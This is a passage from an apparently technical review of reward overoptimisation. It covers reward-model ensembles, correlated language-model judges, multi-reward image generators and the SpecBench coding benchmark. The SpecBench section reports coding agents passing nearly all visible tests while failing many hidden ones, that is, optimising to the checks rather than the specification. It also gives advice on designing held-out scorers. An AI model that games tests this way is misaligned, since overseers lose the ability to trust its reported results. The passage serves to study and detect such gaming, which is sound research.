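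This casts doubt on a check that resembles the data control for molecules. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier team that split its preference data in two, trained a reward model on each part, then optimised against one model and measured with the other. Both models had the same pretraining data, so the gap between them may have understated the problem.

Using a different pretraining seed helps only modestly. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models on the combined score of five reward models with different pretraining, the results were better than with a single reward model, but some faults remained. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. The five reward models had learned from the same preference data and made the same mistakes.

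For their own evaluation, the researchers added PaLM 2 Large as a judge that had not been trained on the preference data. In one of the three tasks, though, the model being graded was a small version of PaLM 2, and a judge might favour answers that resemble its own. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing the optimised model with its earlier version. A constant preference for PaLM 2 answers would help both versions equally, but a preference that grew during training would not cancel out.

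A judge from another company is not necessarily independent. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

The language models Gehrmann tested matched the human labels in roughly 70% to 74% of cases. Two judges that were each right 72% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only about 60% of answers. Gehrmann infers that the models rely on similar features of the texts. The 89% agreement shows that their verdicts are far from independent, but not how many errors they share, because some human labels may have been wrong and both models right.

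### Rewards that rise or fall together

Text-to-image generators can also train on reward models. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four. CLIP and ICT mainly measure how well an image fits its prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preferences. When the researchers trained a generator on CLIP alone, the average scores changed as follows.

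| Reward | After 200 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | +3.40% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −4.38% |
| Mean of the four | +0.88% | +1.57% |

The mean is above its starting value at both points, although both preference scores get worse. A team that used only ICT as its held-out reward would also have seen an improvement. ICT was among the best of the four at predicting people's choices, with 87.6% accuracy against CLIP's 60.3%. A scorer can therefore be accurate on ordinary images and still be a poor check on a particular kind of optimisation.

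Averaging over images can also hide a problem. Suppose training raises two rewards by 0.1 each for 90 of 100 images and lowers them by 0.5 each for the other ten. The average of each reward still rises by 0.04, even though ten images got worse on both.

Ba and colleagues therefore count images instead. They compare each image with the one that the original generator made for the same prompt, and compute two rates:

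- The joint domination rate is the share of new images that are at least as good on every reward and better on at least one.
- The joint collapse rate is the share that are at least as bad on every reward and worse on at least one.

Most images fall into neither group because some of their rewards rise and others fall. The table shows the share of images that score higher than the original on each reward, the mean of those shares, and the two joint rates over all four rewards. PG-OT is the researchers' own method, which trains on several rewards and sets a separate target for each prompt.

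| Training | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Mean | Joint domination | Joint collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT only | 57.0% | 36.8% | 47.1% | 48.7% | 47.4% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| HP only | 52.5% | 90.3% | 44.3% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| CLIP only | 49.0% | 47.1% | 52.6% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HPS only | 50.1% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 88.3% | 54.3% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| PG-OT | 56.4% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

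Training on HPS alone improved only 8.0% of images on all four rewards, compared with the 6.25% expected if each reward were an independent coin toss. The mean is above 50%, which by itself suggests a modest improvement.

The joint collapse rate is more lenient when it includes the reward used in training. The HPS-trained generator has one of the lowest rates, at 3.1%, but 88.3% of its images had a higher HPS score and so could not count as collapsed, however bad they looked. Leaving out the optimised reward would make the test stricter. FD-r3 leaves out the networks used in training for the same reason.

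Ba and colleagues report that their method beat the best alternative, training on HP alone, by 11 points in joint domination on ICT and HP. That figure is doubtful. The HP-trained generator's images won on ICT in 52.5% of cases and on HP in 90.3%, so at least 42.7% must have won on both, but the published joint rate is 36.15%. These numbers cannot all be correct unless the rates treat ties differently.

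The better evidence for PG-OT comes from measures other than the four rewards. Its images got better average scores than the original generator's from three other image raters. In a separate study with 300 prompts, ten annotators preferred its images to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons and to the HP-trained generator's in 61%.

### Visible and hidden tests for code

Programs that write software usually work towards passing a set of tests. The tests are not a trained model, but the optimisation problem is similar. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured it with 30 programming tasks, from a small data reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has three parts:

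- A written specification describes what the software must do.
- Visible tests check its features one at a time. The coding agent can run them as often as it likes within its budget.
- Hidden tests check the same features in combination, and the agent never sees them.

For a database, the visible tests might check separately whether it can join two tables and whether it can group the results, while a hidden test asks for both at once. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates,

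$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

A reference program passes every test in both sets, so a gap of 0 is always possible. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests clearly differed. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though even the strongest models had one. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under each of three strategies for revising the code.

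The gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was larger for larger tasks. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test but failed every hidden one. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, though ($R^2=0.21$).

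A test that combines features is harder to pass, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any positive gap as a sign that the agent optimised the visible tests at the expense of the specification. Suppose an honest programmer's features each work in 95% of situations, independently. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time and a test of three passes 86% of the time, a gap of 9 points even though the programmer made no attempt to suit the tests. The reference program passes both sets, which shows that they can be passed but not that they are equally hard.

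A baseline would help here, as it did for molecules. An agent could write the program from the specification without running the visible tests, and the program could then be scored on both the visible and the held-out tests. The gap between those two scores would be the baseline, and only the additional gap that appears when the agent works towards the visible tests would count as overoptimisation.

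Some of this evidence comes from the researchers' measurements over time. For both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the typical gap started small and grew during later revisions. The tests stayed the same, so differences in difficulty alone would not produce that pattern.

Selection had a less consistent effect. One strategy always kept the version with the best visible score, which should favour programs that suit the visible tests. Codex had its largest gap with this strategy, but OpenCode, an open-source agent, did better with it than with a broader search.

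### What the scorers share, and when to compare them

Each held-out scorer in these experiments differs from the optimised one in some respects and matches it in others.

| Optimised scorer | Held-out scorer | Main difference | Still shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule classifier | Model control | Random seed | Training molecules, method, description of molecules |
| Molecule classifier | Data control | Training molecules | Method, description of molecules |
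| Reward model | Reward model from another pretraining run | Pretraining seed | Text collection, preference data, design |
| Training judge | Gold judge | Model family | Rubric |
| Visible tests | Hidden tests | Test cases | Specification |

The last column shows where errors can go unnoticed. A team worried about its preference data needs a scorer trained on different data, since changing the seed won't help. If the concern is the rubric, the team needs people or judges who assess the answers without it. The held-out scorer should also not be closely related to the model it grades. If it is, the team should at least compare the model with an earlier version of itself.

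Changing one thing at a time, as the two molecule controls do, helps to locate an error. When the source of an error is unknown, changing everything at once is better for catching it, but it is then harder to tell what caused a gap.

A baseline is best measured before optimisation begins, with the same scorers that will be used later. For text, a simple start is to score the original model's outputs with both judges. This was not enough for molecules, because the classifiers' scores differed most for high-scoring molecules. The baseline had to show the expected control score at each level of the optimised score, using examples that none of the classifiers had been trained on.

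Later comparisons need to be frequent enough to catch a peak. In the medical run, a single check at the end would have missed the higher gold score at step 240. But the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Checking every 20 steps over 600 steps gives 30 gold scores. If they all had the same true value and independent errors with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest would average about 1 point above that value. This could account for a noticeable part of the 3-point fall on medical questions, but not of the 21.5-point fall on science.

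A team that keeps the model the gold judge scored highest has also used that judge to select it, so the final check needs new prompts and another judge.
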